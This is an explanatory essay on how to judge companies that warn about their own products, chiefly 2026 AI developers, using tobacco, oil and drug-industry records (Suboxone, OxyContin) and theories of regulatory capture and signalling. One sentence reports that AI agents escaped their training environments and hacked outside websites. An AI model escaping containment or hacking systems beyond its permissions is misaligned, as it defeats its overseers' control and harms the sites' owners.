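# What companies that warned about their own products did afterwards

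## What counts as a warning, as restraint and as capture

An own-product warning is a public statement by a company that its own product, or the technology it sells, can cause serious harm. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which train some of the most capable AI models, gave such warnings in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations. They called the leading American models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing before release. Reporters asked what the companies had to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) pointed to the coming US midterm elections and to the money that AI companies and their investors stood to make from share listings. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.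 By December Google DeepMind had joined them in asking for strict limits, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

The argument over motives is hard to settle because outsiders can see a company's conduct but not its motives. Drug makers, nuclear vendors, cigarette companies, chemical firms, oil companies, social media companies and crypto exchanges have also warned about their own products or industries, some of them decades ago, and there is now a record of what they did next.

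### Denial is the usual response

Companies with hazardous products have mostly denied the hazard, and tobacco is the best-known case. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty in 1954 while research they funded privately supported the link. A US federal court eventually found a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public", as *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts.

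The oil industry followed a similar course. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, tied rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that six months earlier an engineer had told the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

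Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works and found the same broad strategies for bending science in eight sectors, including alcohol, gambling, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The resemblance is partly due to companies copying tobacco, whose methods *The disinformation playbook* describes as a template for the lead, sugar, and oil and gas industries. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that many companies in other industries also worked with tobacco firms on the rules for making policy, to make public health laws harder to pass.

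A company can also say nothing about its products' risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risk. Among the companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, roughly the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. So the companies that warn prominently about their own products are a small and unusual group, in AI as in other industries.

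### Sorting the warnings

Hazard statements that a law required do not count as warnings here. *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) traces the American history of such statements, from "poison" labels on a dozen highly toxic chemicals under a 1927 act to warnings on cigarette packs from 1966 and on saccharin products from 1977. Cigarette makers printed the 1966 label because Congress required it, and they had lobbied for that single mild line in place of something stronger.

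A share prospectus is a borderline case of a warning, because US securities law obliges a company to tell prospective shareholders about the main risks but lets it choose the words. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 includes the possibility that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, by the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length proves little, because the same count gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and lawyers write these sections partly to protect the company from its own shareholders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A voluntary statement is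 better evidence of what a company wants the public to believe. One example is the 38-page essay of January 2026, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of civilization-level damage from superhuman AI.

Among voluntary warnings, three features matter most: timing, target and promise.

Timing means whether the company spoke before or after outsiders had shown the harm. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, so a cigarette company that conceded the point in 1990 told smokers only what they could already have read. An oil company that published its climate forecasts in the 1970s would have disclosed valuable information. For AI, the evidence varies by harm. Drawing on an international scientific assessment, Bommasani and colleagues in 2025 listed scams, biased outputs and privacy violations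 as harms with clear evidence, and AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of human control as risks with growing but unclear evidence. By September 2026, ABC News had reported that AI agents from leading companies had got out of their training environments and hacked outside websites. A warning about loss of control in 2026 therefore comes partly after the fact, though the worst versions of it remain forecasts.

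A company may warn about a product it sells now, one it used to rely on, or its rivals' products. Warning about a current product puts revenue at risk, while warning about an old one can help sell its replacement. A warning about a whole technology is harder to classify, because it covers both the company and its competitors and may hurt the competitors more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings have mostly been of this kind, about the most advanced models as a class.

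A warning commits the company to nothing unless it comes with a promise. Outsiders can check a promise that has a date or a measurable threshold. If breaking it would be expensive, it becomes a costly commitment, which is more informative than words. Many promises are conditional. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Such a conditional promise is hard to break, because the company can always point to a competitor that did not go along.

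### Restraint, regulatory advantage, or neither

Restraint means giving up sales, speed or capability because of the hazard, beyond what law or the market already required. For example, suppose a company announces that its portable gas heaters can fill a closed room with carbon monoxide. It would show restraint if it stopped selling them for two winters while it designed a shut-off sensor, even though no regulator had ordered it to act and shops still wanted the heaters.

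Regulatory advantage means a law or ruling that leaves the company better off than its rivals, whether or not it also serves the public. Suppose the heater company goes on selling and asks the legislature to require a shut-off sensor on every heater, knowing that it holds the patent on the only such sensor that works. The legislature agrees, fewer people die, and every competitor pays the company a royalty. Rivals here include sellers of substitutes, so a cap on damages for gas heater accidents counts because it gives all gas heater companies an edge over the makers of electric heaters, even though it gives none of them an edge over each other.

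The company may also print its warning in a brochure, sell as many heaters as before and see no change in the law. This counts as neither restraint nor capture, because the company has given nothing up and the rules of competition have not changed, though it may have won some goodwill or a reputation for candour.

A company can show restraint and also gain a regulatory advantage. The heater company might withdraw its product for two winters and then get its sensor law. The royalties would not change the fact that it had given up sales and prevented accidents. But the withdrawal would have cost it much less if it knew before withdrawing that the law was coming.

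### Where advantage becomes capture

People who distrust the AI warnings often say the danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature serves the companies it oversees at the public's expense. The sensor law above is not capture, because the public got what it needed. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that an industry's gain from a regulation is "deeply insufficient" evidence of capture. Almost any rule moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed", as the economist Roger Noll put it in a line they quote.

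Their standard has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The heater company's conduct would count as capture under this standard if it persuaded a safety agency to adopt a rule that only its patented sensor satisfies, while hiding tests in which a cheaper sensor worked just as well.

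Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss would call it weak if the agency's rule still saved enough lives to leave the public better off than with no rule. They would call it strong if the rule made heaters so expensive that people went back to burning charcoal indoors and more of them died. The public would then be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

Intent alone doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because he expected the commission to grow more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected, not what the commission later did.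 A private note in which an AI executive hoped for helpful rules would have the same limit.

The public interest is the hardest part of capture to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes a workable substitute, which is to ask whether industry has moved policy away from the statute's purpose. This test suits an agency applying an existing law, but it works less well for AI, where companies are trying to influence the statutes themselves and may have helped shape the purpose used to judge policy.

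Writers on AI often use "capture" more loosely. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, from a research group in Ireland, looked for 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases. These cases help show how companies try to influence policy, but a case need not show that any policy changed. People also disagree about how capture would affect regulation. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. People suspicious of companies that warn about their own products often have nearly the opposite concern, that these companies want strict rules because smaller competitors could not meet them.

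### Judging a company after its warning

The same four questions apply to a drug company and an AI developer:

- What did the company say about the hazard?
- What did it promise?
- What did it do in the years that followed?
- What would it probably have done anyway?

The last question is the hardest, and it decides whether conduct counts as restraint. Companies reduce hazards for many ordinary reasons. Robinson and colleagues list several that apply once buyers hear of a risk: the producer may learn that the danger is worse than it thought, it can no longer profit from its customers' ignorance, and lawsuits become more likely. Competition adds to the pressure. In their illustration, removing a hazard might raise demand by only 15%, too little to make the change worthwhile for a monopolist, while a company with close competitors might gain 40% by taking their customers. US rules in force since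 2006 require food companies to list trans fat, but let them list zero if a serving contains less than half a gram. A biscuit maker that changed its recipe so that it could list zero may simply have been responding to its market.

A comparison group can help when there are many companies to study. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the country made them report emissions. The comparison matters because emissions might have been falling everywhere. A single company seldom has such a good match, so the next best evidence is what its closest competitors did at the time, what it had planned before the warning, and whether it lost anything by the decision. These questions all apply to OpenAI's training pause, which would not count as restraint if the engineers needed it anyway, even if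 the announcement was sincere.

### Which cases survive, and for how long

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases studied differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Companies that warn, for example, may differ from those that don't. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which rejects the suspicions about motive, shows that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. If Anthropic turns out to be more careful than its competitors, the reason may be the kind of people who founded it, and the same warning from another company might not predict how careful that company will be.

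The evidence also depends on which companies left records. Legg and colleagues included only works on how industries influence science, and kept searching until they stopped finding new strategies. That is a sensible way to catalogue tactics, but it cannot show what share of companies behaved badly. An earlier study of five industries, which they built on, relied mostly on documents released through litigation. A company that warned early and withdrew its product might never have been sued, so its documents might never have become public. The bias can also run the other way, because companies advertise their good deeds and a quietly broken promise may go unnoticed. The survey by Saeri and colleagues sampled companies by stock-market value, so it left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no listed shares.

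The verdict on a company can depend on how long it is followed. Someone judging the cigarette makers in 1966 would have seen a health warning on every pack. The largest companies settled with the American states only in 1998, after lawsuits had exposed their deception. Their payments over the next 25 years came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they credit many AI companies with publishing safety frameworks. But they say it will take time to see whether the companies' conduct matches their declarations.

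Waiting also makes it harder to connect what a company does with what it once said. After twenty years, the managers who gave the warning have usually left, the product has changed, and new laws have come in. The AI warnings of 2026 have the opposite problem of being too recent, and some are only days old in early December.

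## Economic theory: why a company would warn about its own product

Until AI companies have a longer record, economic theory can help predict what they will do next. A company that warns about its own product may be sincerely worried but unable to slow down alone. It may want a rule that costs its rivals more than itself, or hope a voluntary promise will prevent a stricter law. It may want protection from lawsuits, or it may be advertising how powerful the product is. The danger could be real under all five explanations, so showing that it is real doesn't tell us which is right.

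### Sincere concern and the prisoner's dilemma

In 1969, after a hockey stick injured the player Teddy Green's brain, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet. He did not wear one because the other players did not, but he said that everyone would if the league required it. A third player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said. Schelling (1973) remarked in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that Boston television viewers knew Awrey did not wear one.

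The economist Schelling began his analysis of such choices with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by being careless, whatever the others do, yet if all are careless they end up worse off than if all had been careful. In his version for many participants, k is the size of the smallest group that can gain by restraining itself while everyone else carries on. If k is three, three companies could profitably agree to be careful without any law. But such a group may not exist. Schelling pointed out that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint.

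Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI while all three worked at OpenAI. Suppose one developer cuts its safety testing to move faster. Its rivals can then expect to place lower in the race, so they cut their testing too. They all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. A sincerely worried developer in this position would keep selling and ask for a rule that binds everyone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition. If the law held no company liable for misuse, safeguards against it might not have paid for themselves.

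People at AI companies now argue the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to Quartz, the January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive argues that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it.

The argument depends on a large reward for coming first. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, and they offer their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive for a drug company. Competition is therefore an excuse only to the extent that rivals would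 have taken the business a company gave up. A company that never meant to slow down can use the same excuse, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference until somebody offers the rule.

### Regulation that an industry wants

Schelling assumed that all participants were alike, so in his model a helmet rule would favour nobody. Companies differ, and some gain from rules that look like burdens. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry could want subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes, and help in fixing prices. Barriers to entry are often worth more than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that take a share. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had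 not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's main test used state limits on trucks, a substitute for rail freight. Trucks began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found that states set higher weight limits where railroads specialised in long hauls, which trucks could not yet do well, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were better. The last result fits a legislature trying to protect its roads, so the public interest may also explain some of the differences between states.

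Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that people now cite Stigler's article for the idea of "regulatory capture", although he never used that phrase in it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the article in arguing that laws written for AI will entrench the largest technology companies. But Stigler also thought that politics gives small companies more influence than the market does, so the biggest company in an industry can't count on getting the rule it wants. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, for example, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%.

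The economist Bruce Yandle went to work for a White House council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators about costs. He found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this as an alliance between people with moral aims and people with commercial ones. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The Baptists give a public reason for the laws that the bootleggers could not give themselves.

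Yandle had separate groups in mind, but an AI developer that warns about its own models may combine the two, with founders who fear the technology and investors who would like fewer competitors. Evidence of the investors' motive would not show that the founders' fear was false.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a burden that it shares with its rivals. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. The large company loses more than its victim because it sells more, and its later profits are uncertain. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the company charge more. They mention mandatory product standards as a burden that might shut out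 rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with costs that vary with output. The calculation is simpler for a fixed cost that drives the rival out.

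Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a year and an entrant earns $15 million. A new safety rule requires each to run a testing laboratory that costs $20 million a year, however much it sells. The entrant would now lose $5 million a year, so it leaves. Its customers are worth $30 million a year to the incumbent, which now earns 100 − 20 + 30 = $110 million. The incumbent gains $10 million a year overall, even though it could truthfully tell legislators that the rule costs it $20 million. This result depends on the entrant earning less than the laboratory costs. If the entrant earned $25 million, it could pay for the laboratory and stay, and the incumbent's profit would fall to $80 million.

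Now suppose that the rule costs each company 2% of its sales. The incumbent sells $1 billion, the entrant sells $150 million, and both keep 10% of sales as profit before paying for the rule. The incumbent still pays $20 million, but the entrant pays only $3 million, keeps $12 million and stays in business. The incumbent gains no customers, and its profit falls from $100 million to $80 million, apart from whatever it can recover by raising prices. A higher percentage would not help the incumbent, because a charge large enough to remove the entrant would also take all of the incumbent's original profit. Salop and Scheffman's condition gives a similar answer. If buyers respond to price, the price rises by less than the rivals' extra cost per unit, so a dominant company that pays the same extra cost per unit loses money.

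Many real safety rules have large fixed costs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the proof of safety and effectiveness that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which many small banks closed. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm and still reduce competition. The kind of regulation a company requests is therefore better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would favour fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. In the example of the incumbent and the entrant, exempting companies with sales below $500 million would leave the incumbent paying for its laboratory and the entrant paying nothing.

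The rival's product may even be a copy of the company's own. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to ban a pesticide whose patent Syngenta had once held. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit*, argues that companies seek bans on their older products to make room for patented replacements, which cost more and face no generic competition. She studied changes between 1996 and 2015 in the amount of pesticide residue that US rules allow on food. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after she accounted for the main safety characteristics of each pesticide, according to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019). The older pesticides may still have been dangerous. Her result concerns why companies complained about them and not about their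 profitable products.

### Promises that keep a law away

A company can also act to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees the cuts and decides whether to pay for a campaign for a law. Finally, the companies produce and sell under whatever rules result. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to a town and a campaign for it would cost $30 million. If the local factory makes cuts that reduce the law's remaining value to $29 million, the town has no reason to campaign, and the factory avoids the rest of what the law would have required.

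When campaigning for a law would cost the public more than the law is worth to them, companies need not cut anything. When campaigning is very cheap, companies may have to cut so much to head off a law that they prefer to fight it. Voluntary restraint is most likely between these extremes, where the threat of a law is serious but the public would still accept smaller cuts than the law would bring.

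In the 1998 working-paper version, Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals. American factories had to report their releases of these chemicals from 1987, but no law limited the releases, which fell by 40% in five years. Factories released less per dollar of goods shipped in states with higher per-capita membership in two large conservation groups. The calculation allowed for the possibility that pollution affected membership. Membership is still an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, since a state with many conservationists may also have customers and managers who dislike pollution.

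The model explains voluntary promises better than it explains warnings. Maxwell and colleagues thought the reporting law made companies cut more by giving campaigners free information, which made campaigning cheaper. A company that announces an unknown hazard also gives campaigners free information, and so makes it cheaper to campaign against the company. Warning would make more sense once the public was already alarmed, and if the company announced a voluntary programme at the same time.

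Under the conditions that Maxwell and colleagues set out, forestalling regulation with voluntary cuts leaves both the companies and the public better off than fighting over a law would. But the model assumes that the companies can't reverse the cuts once the threat of a law has passed. Companies can later drop or rewrite many of the promises they make.

### Protection from lawsuits

A customer who knew a product was dangerous and used it anyway usually has a weaker claim against the seller, which is one reason tobacco companies could cite the warning labels on cigarette packs in their defense in court. A company may also want a statute that limits its liability, as nuclear vendors did. The warning then helps persuade legislators that the industry can't survive ordinary lawsuits.

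In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting AI developers from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models, if the developers voluntarily accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Ball argues that this protection would give developers a reason to meet a higher standard of care. A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would also want the protection, and would try to make the standard easy to meet.

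A warning can also help people who sue the company, because it shows that the company knew of the danger. It is a weak defense against a bystander who never bought the product or agreed to the risk, and Askell and colleagues expect AI to harm many such people. They also observe that a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. A developer worth $10 billion that caused $100 billion of damage would leave others to bear most of the loss even if no law capped its liability. A cap would therefore be worth more to it in moderate accidents, where it could afford to pay for the damage.

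### Danger as advertising

Alexander describes a popular suspicion that AI warnings serve as advertising, since a model clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to run a customer's business. The argument works for AI because the same abilities make a model useful and dangerous, but it would not work for cigarettes, because smokers get nothing from the part that causes cancer. Alexander also mentions a related suspicion that talk of extinction distracts the public from smaller harms such as plagiarism.

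He answers both suspicions by pointing out that researchers with nothing to sell have the same fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about why they would repeat it, because a true statement can be good advertising. If advertising were the main purpose, the warnings should cluster around product launches and share sales, and the company should lose interest in giving them when legislators propose limits on what it may sell.

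### How much a warning should change the odds

Companies can give the same warning for different motives, so a warning alone should change an observer's opinion only a little. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20 companies in every 100 would show restraint, and that 60% of these companies give warnings. That makes 12. Of the other 80 companies, 30% also warn, because warning is cheap and may be useful, which makes 24. So 12 of the 36 companies that warn would show restraint:

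(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

The warning has raised the chance from 20% to 33%, and most companies that warn would still not show restraint. Now suppose that half of the companies that would show restraint make a costly commitment, such as paying a large penalty if they release a product before outsiders have tested it. Only 5% of the others do so. That gives 10 companies of the first kind and 4 of the second:

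(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

A signal's value depends on how much more often one kind of company sends it than the other. Companies that would show restraint are twice as likely as the others to warn, but ten times as likely to make the commitment. If warnings became fashionable and both kinds gave them equally often, a warning would leave the chance that a company would show restraint at 20%. An expensive commitment would also lose its value if companies with no intention of holding back could afford it just as easily.

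### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Sales | Lobbying | Conduct once the requested rule is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern held back by competition | Continues while rivals do; slows if enough of them slow too | Asks for limits that bind everyone, itself included | Supports the rule even if it loses its lead |
| Raising rivals' costs | Continues and expects to gain customers | Wants fixed costs or standards it already meets; opposes exemptions for small rivals | Supports versions that cost rivals more and fights versions that cost it more |
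| Forestalling regulation | Gives up just enough to keep a law away | Offers voluntary codes in place of law | Opposes or delays the rule; drops its promises when the threat passes |
| Liability shield | Continues, with warnings attached | Asks for damage caps or legal protection | Supports the rule only while the protection stays in it |
| Advertising the product's power | Tries to sell more, especially after a warning | Does little beyond public statements | Loses interest, or opposes limits on sales |

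Sincere concern and a wish to raise rivals' costs are the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart. Under either one, the company keeps selling, asks for a binding rule and supports it when it comes. The company would act differently under the two explanations only if somebody proposed a version of the rule that would cost it more than its rivals, which may never happen. A costly commitment does not always show which explanation is right, because a company that has already paid for an expensive safety system has a commercial reason to want a law that makes everyone else buy one.

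The motive for voluntary pollution cuts is also ambiguous. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons a company might make them, including deterring campaigners, bringing on stricter standards that burden its rivals, and avoiding future liability. A company worried about the harm might make the same cuts. A company that was trying to forestall a law should relax its efforts once the law is no longer likely to pass, but that test takes years and can't be used if the threat never goes away.

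Opposition to a bill is also hard to interpret. A company that wants no regulation will oppose it, but a company whose warnings were sincere may also oppose a bill it thinks is badly written. The amendments a company asks for are better evidence of its motives, particularly if they would remove limits it had earlier said were necessary.

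## Regulators' files: drug makers that called their own older drugs unsafe

Drug makers have to put their requests to the regulator in writing, and many of these requests become public. When a company tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that one of its own drugs is dangerous, the file usually shows when it gave the warning, what data it had and what the FDA thought of the data. If the matter ends in court, sales figures and admissions may also become public. Between 2010 and 2013, three companies gave nearly the same warning about their own products. Each had replaced an older tablet with a version it called safer, and argued that the danger of the old tablet was a reason to keep generic copies off the market.

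Congress created a shortcut for generic drugs in 1984. A generic company doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials if it shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as a drug the FDA has already approved, and that the body absorbs it in the same way. Pharmacists can then supply the generic when a doctor prescribes the brand. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, says in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) that generics typically take more than 80% of a brand's sales within six months. But if the brand company has stopped selling the original, the FDA must decide why before approving a copy, and it will not approve any generic that relies on a drug withdrawn for safety reasons.

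### Suboxone tablets

Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, contains buprenorphine, an opioid that can stop a small child's breathing. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, which was spun off from its parent company in 2014 and is now called Indivior, had sold Suboxone as a tablet since 2002. The tablet's legal protection from generics ended in October 2009, when sales were above $700 million a year. By then the company had developed a film that also dissolves under the tongue, with a patent running to 2023. It launched the film in September 2010 in single-dose pouches, while the tablets came in bottles.

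On 25 September 2012 Reckitt filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to take or refuse an action. It asked the FDA to refuse any buprenorphine treatment for addiction that lacked child-resistant, single-dose packaging and a campaign to educate patients about the danger to children. It also asked the FDA not to approve any generic Suboxone until the agency had decided whether Reckitt had dropped the tablets for safety reasons. In a press release that day, Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals (2012) called the packaging and education "national public health safeguards". These requirements would also have raised rivals' costs, while Reckitt's film already met the packaging standard.

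The FDA estimated that young children's accidental exposure to buprenorphine led to about 3,000 emergency department visits in 2010 and 2011. Reckitt's evidence that the film was safer came from a study it had commissioned, mostly of calls to poison centres. In early 2012, the rate of accidental exposure among children under six was 8.5 times as high for the tablets as for the film.

The FDA denied the petition on 22 February 2013. In its letter, an exhibit to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014), the FDA agreed that accidental exposures seemed to be falling but found no proof that packaging was the cause. New warnings for doctors, pharmacists and patients had arrived at the same time as the film, and Reckitt's own researchers had written that they could not yet draw firm conclusions about packaging. Of the 187 case reports the FDA read, 131 gave a quantity,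 and 112 of those involved no more than one tablet or strip of film, so limiting a child to a single dose would have made little difference in most of those cases. Some patients also split their doses or took them out of the packaging to store them. The FDA still encouraged companies to use single-dose packs and asked the consumer product safety regulator to consider a standard.

In its letter, the FDA then compared the warning with Reckitt's conduct. Outside experts had told the company in 2006 that nearly a third of reported buprenorphine exposures involved children under six, and it had responded by adding advice on safe storage. The first report of a child's death came in June 2010, but Reckitt kept selling tablets in bottles for more than two years. On 30 August 2012 it told the FDA that its safety programme was working and needed no changes. Nineteen days later it gave notice that it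 would drop the tablets, saying it wanted to protect children. The FDA wrote that the timing "cannot be ignored", because generics were expected soon. Reckitt knew roughly when they would arrive because the FDA had wanted it to work out a joint safety programme with the generic companies.

Reckitt certified in the petition that it had learned of the new findings only around 15 September. It also said it had tried to develop single-dose packs for its American tablets but had run into technical difficulties, although it sold tablets in such packs abroad. These explanations might account for the sudden change of mind, but they don't explain why Reckitt kept shipping the bottled tablets for about six months after announcing that they were too dangerous to sell.

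Reckitt lost little when the FDA denied its petition. The FDA took the full 150 days it had to answer, and it approved the first two generic tablets on the day it replied. The film had 70% of the Suboxone market in September 2012, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. By the time generic tablets reached pharmacies in March 2013, it had 85% of prescriptions, according to the FTC. Pharmacists could not substitute a generic tablet when a prescription was for the film. So even if generics had taken 80% of tablet prescriptions, they would have had only 12% of all Suboxone prescriptions.

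Reckitt stopped distributing its tablets that same month. It had already moved most patients to the replacement, and generics were about to take most of the tablets' remaining sales, so the withdrawal was not an act of restraint. In June the FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) confirmed that the tablets had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, so generic companies could go on copying them.

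### What Indivior admitted

In July 2020 a subsidiary, Indivior Solutions, pleaded guilty to one felony count of making false statements about health care. According to the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*, the company admitted that in October 2012, a few weeks after the petition, it sent the Massachusetts Medicaid programme false data showing that, of all buprenorphine drugs in the state, the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children. Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, pleaded guilty to a related misdemeanour and agreed to pay $600,000, the department said.

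The false data reached officials who were deciding which drugs to pay for. In December 2012, the Massachusetts Office of Medicaid told doctors in *Suboxone Film and Unintentional Pediatric Exposures* that tablets carried a greater risk of accidental exposure than the film, citing Reckitt's press releases and poison-centre data. The programme also agreed to provide the film to patients with children under six.

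No court ruled on the rest of the government's allegations, because Indivior settled. The FTC alleged that the company invented a "safety story" for the film although the FDA had told it that the film might expose children to more risk than the tablets. It also alleged that the company raised the price of the tablets to push patients towards the film, which cost more to make but sold for less. The FTC called the petition fraudulent and said the company knew that filing it could delay generics. The Department of Justice's *Indivior Inc. Indicted for Fraudulently Marketing Prescription Opioid* went further, alleging that executives knew that delaying generics was the main reason for dropping the tablets. The FDA's finding that the data did not support the petition is better established, but it doesn't show what the executives believed.

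Indivior's settlements totaled about $600 million: $289 million in criminal penalties, $300 million for civil claims and $10 million to the FTC. Its former parent had already agreed to pay $1.4 billion. Together, these amounts equal a little under three years of Suboxone sales at the 2009 rate, and the film faced no generic competition until early 2019. These figures can't show whether the switch was profitable, because they compare the settlements with sales rather than profits, and the company would have kept some customers without the switch. But a company that expected to pay years later, if at all, could easily have thought the switch worthwhile.

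The FTC settlement also addresses such warnings by requiring Indivior to tell the FTC about any future citizen petition and hand over the data behind it. The company also agreed not to withdraw a drug after winning approval for another with the same active ingredient.

### OxyContin and Opana ER

Purdue Pharma had a stronger case that its original OxyContin, a slow-release painkiller, was unsafe. People who abused the tablets often crushed them to release the whole dose at once, which could be fatal. In August 2010 Purdue told the FDA that it had stopped shipping the original tablets. The replacement tablets resisted crushing and turned into a thick gel in water.

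Purdue acted more than two and a half years before its patent expired, so it was not reacting to generics that were months away. The harder-to-abuse tablet probably also reduced its sales somewhat, which would make the change at least partly an act of restraint. But acting early also gave Purdue time to move every patient to the new version before generics could arrive, so a company thinking only of its patent might have chosen the same date.

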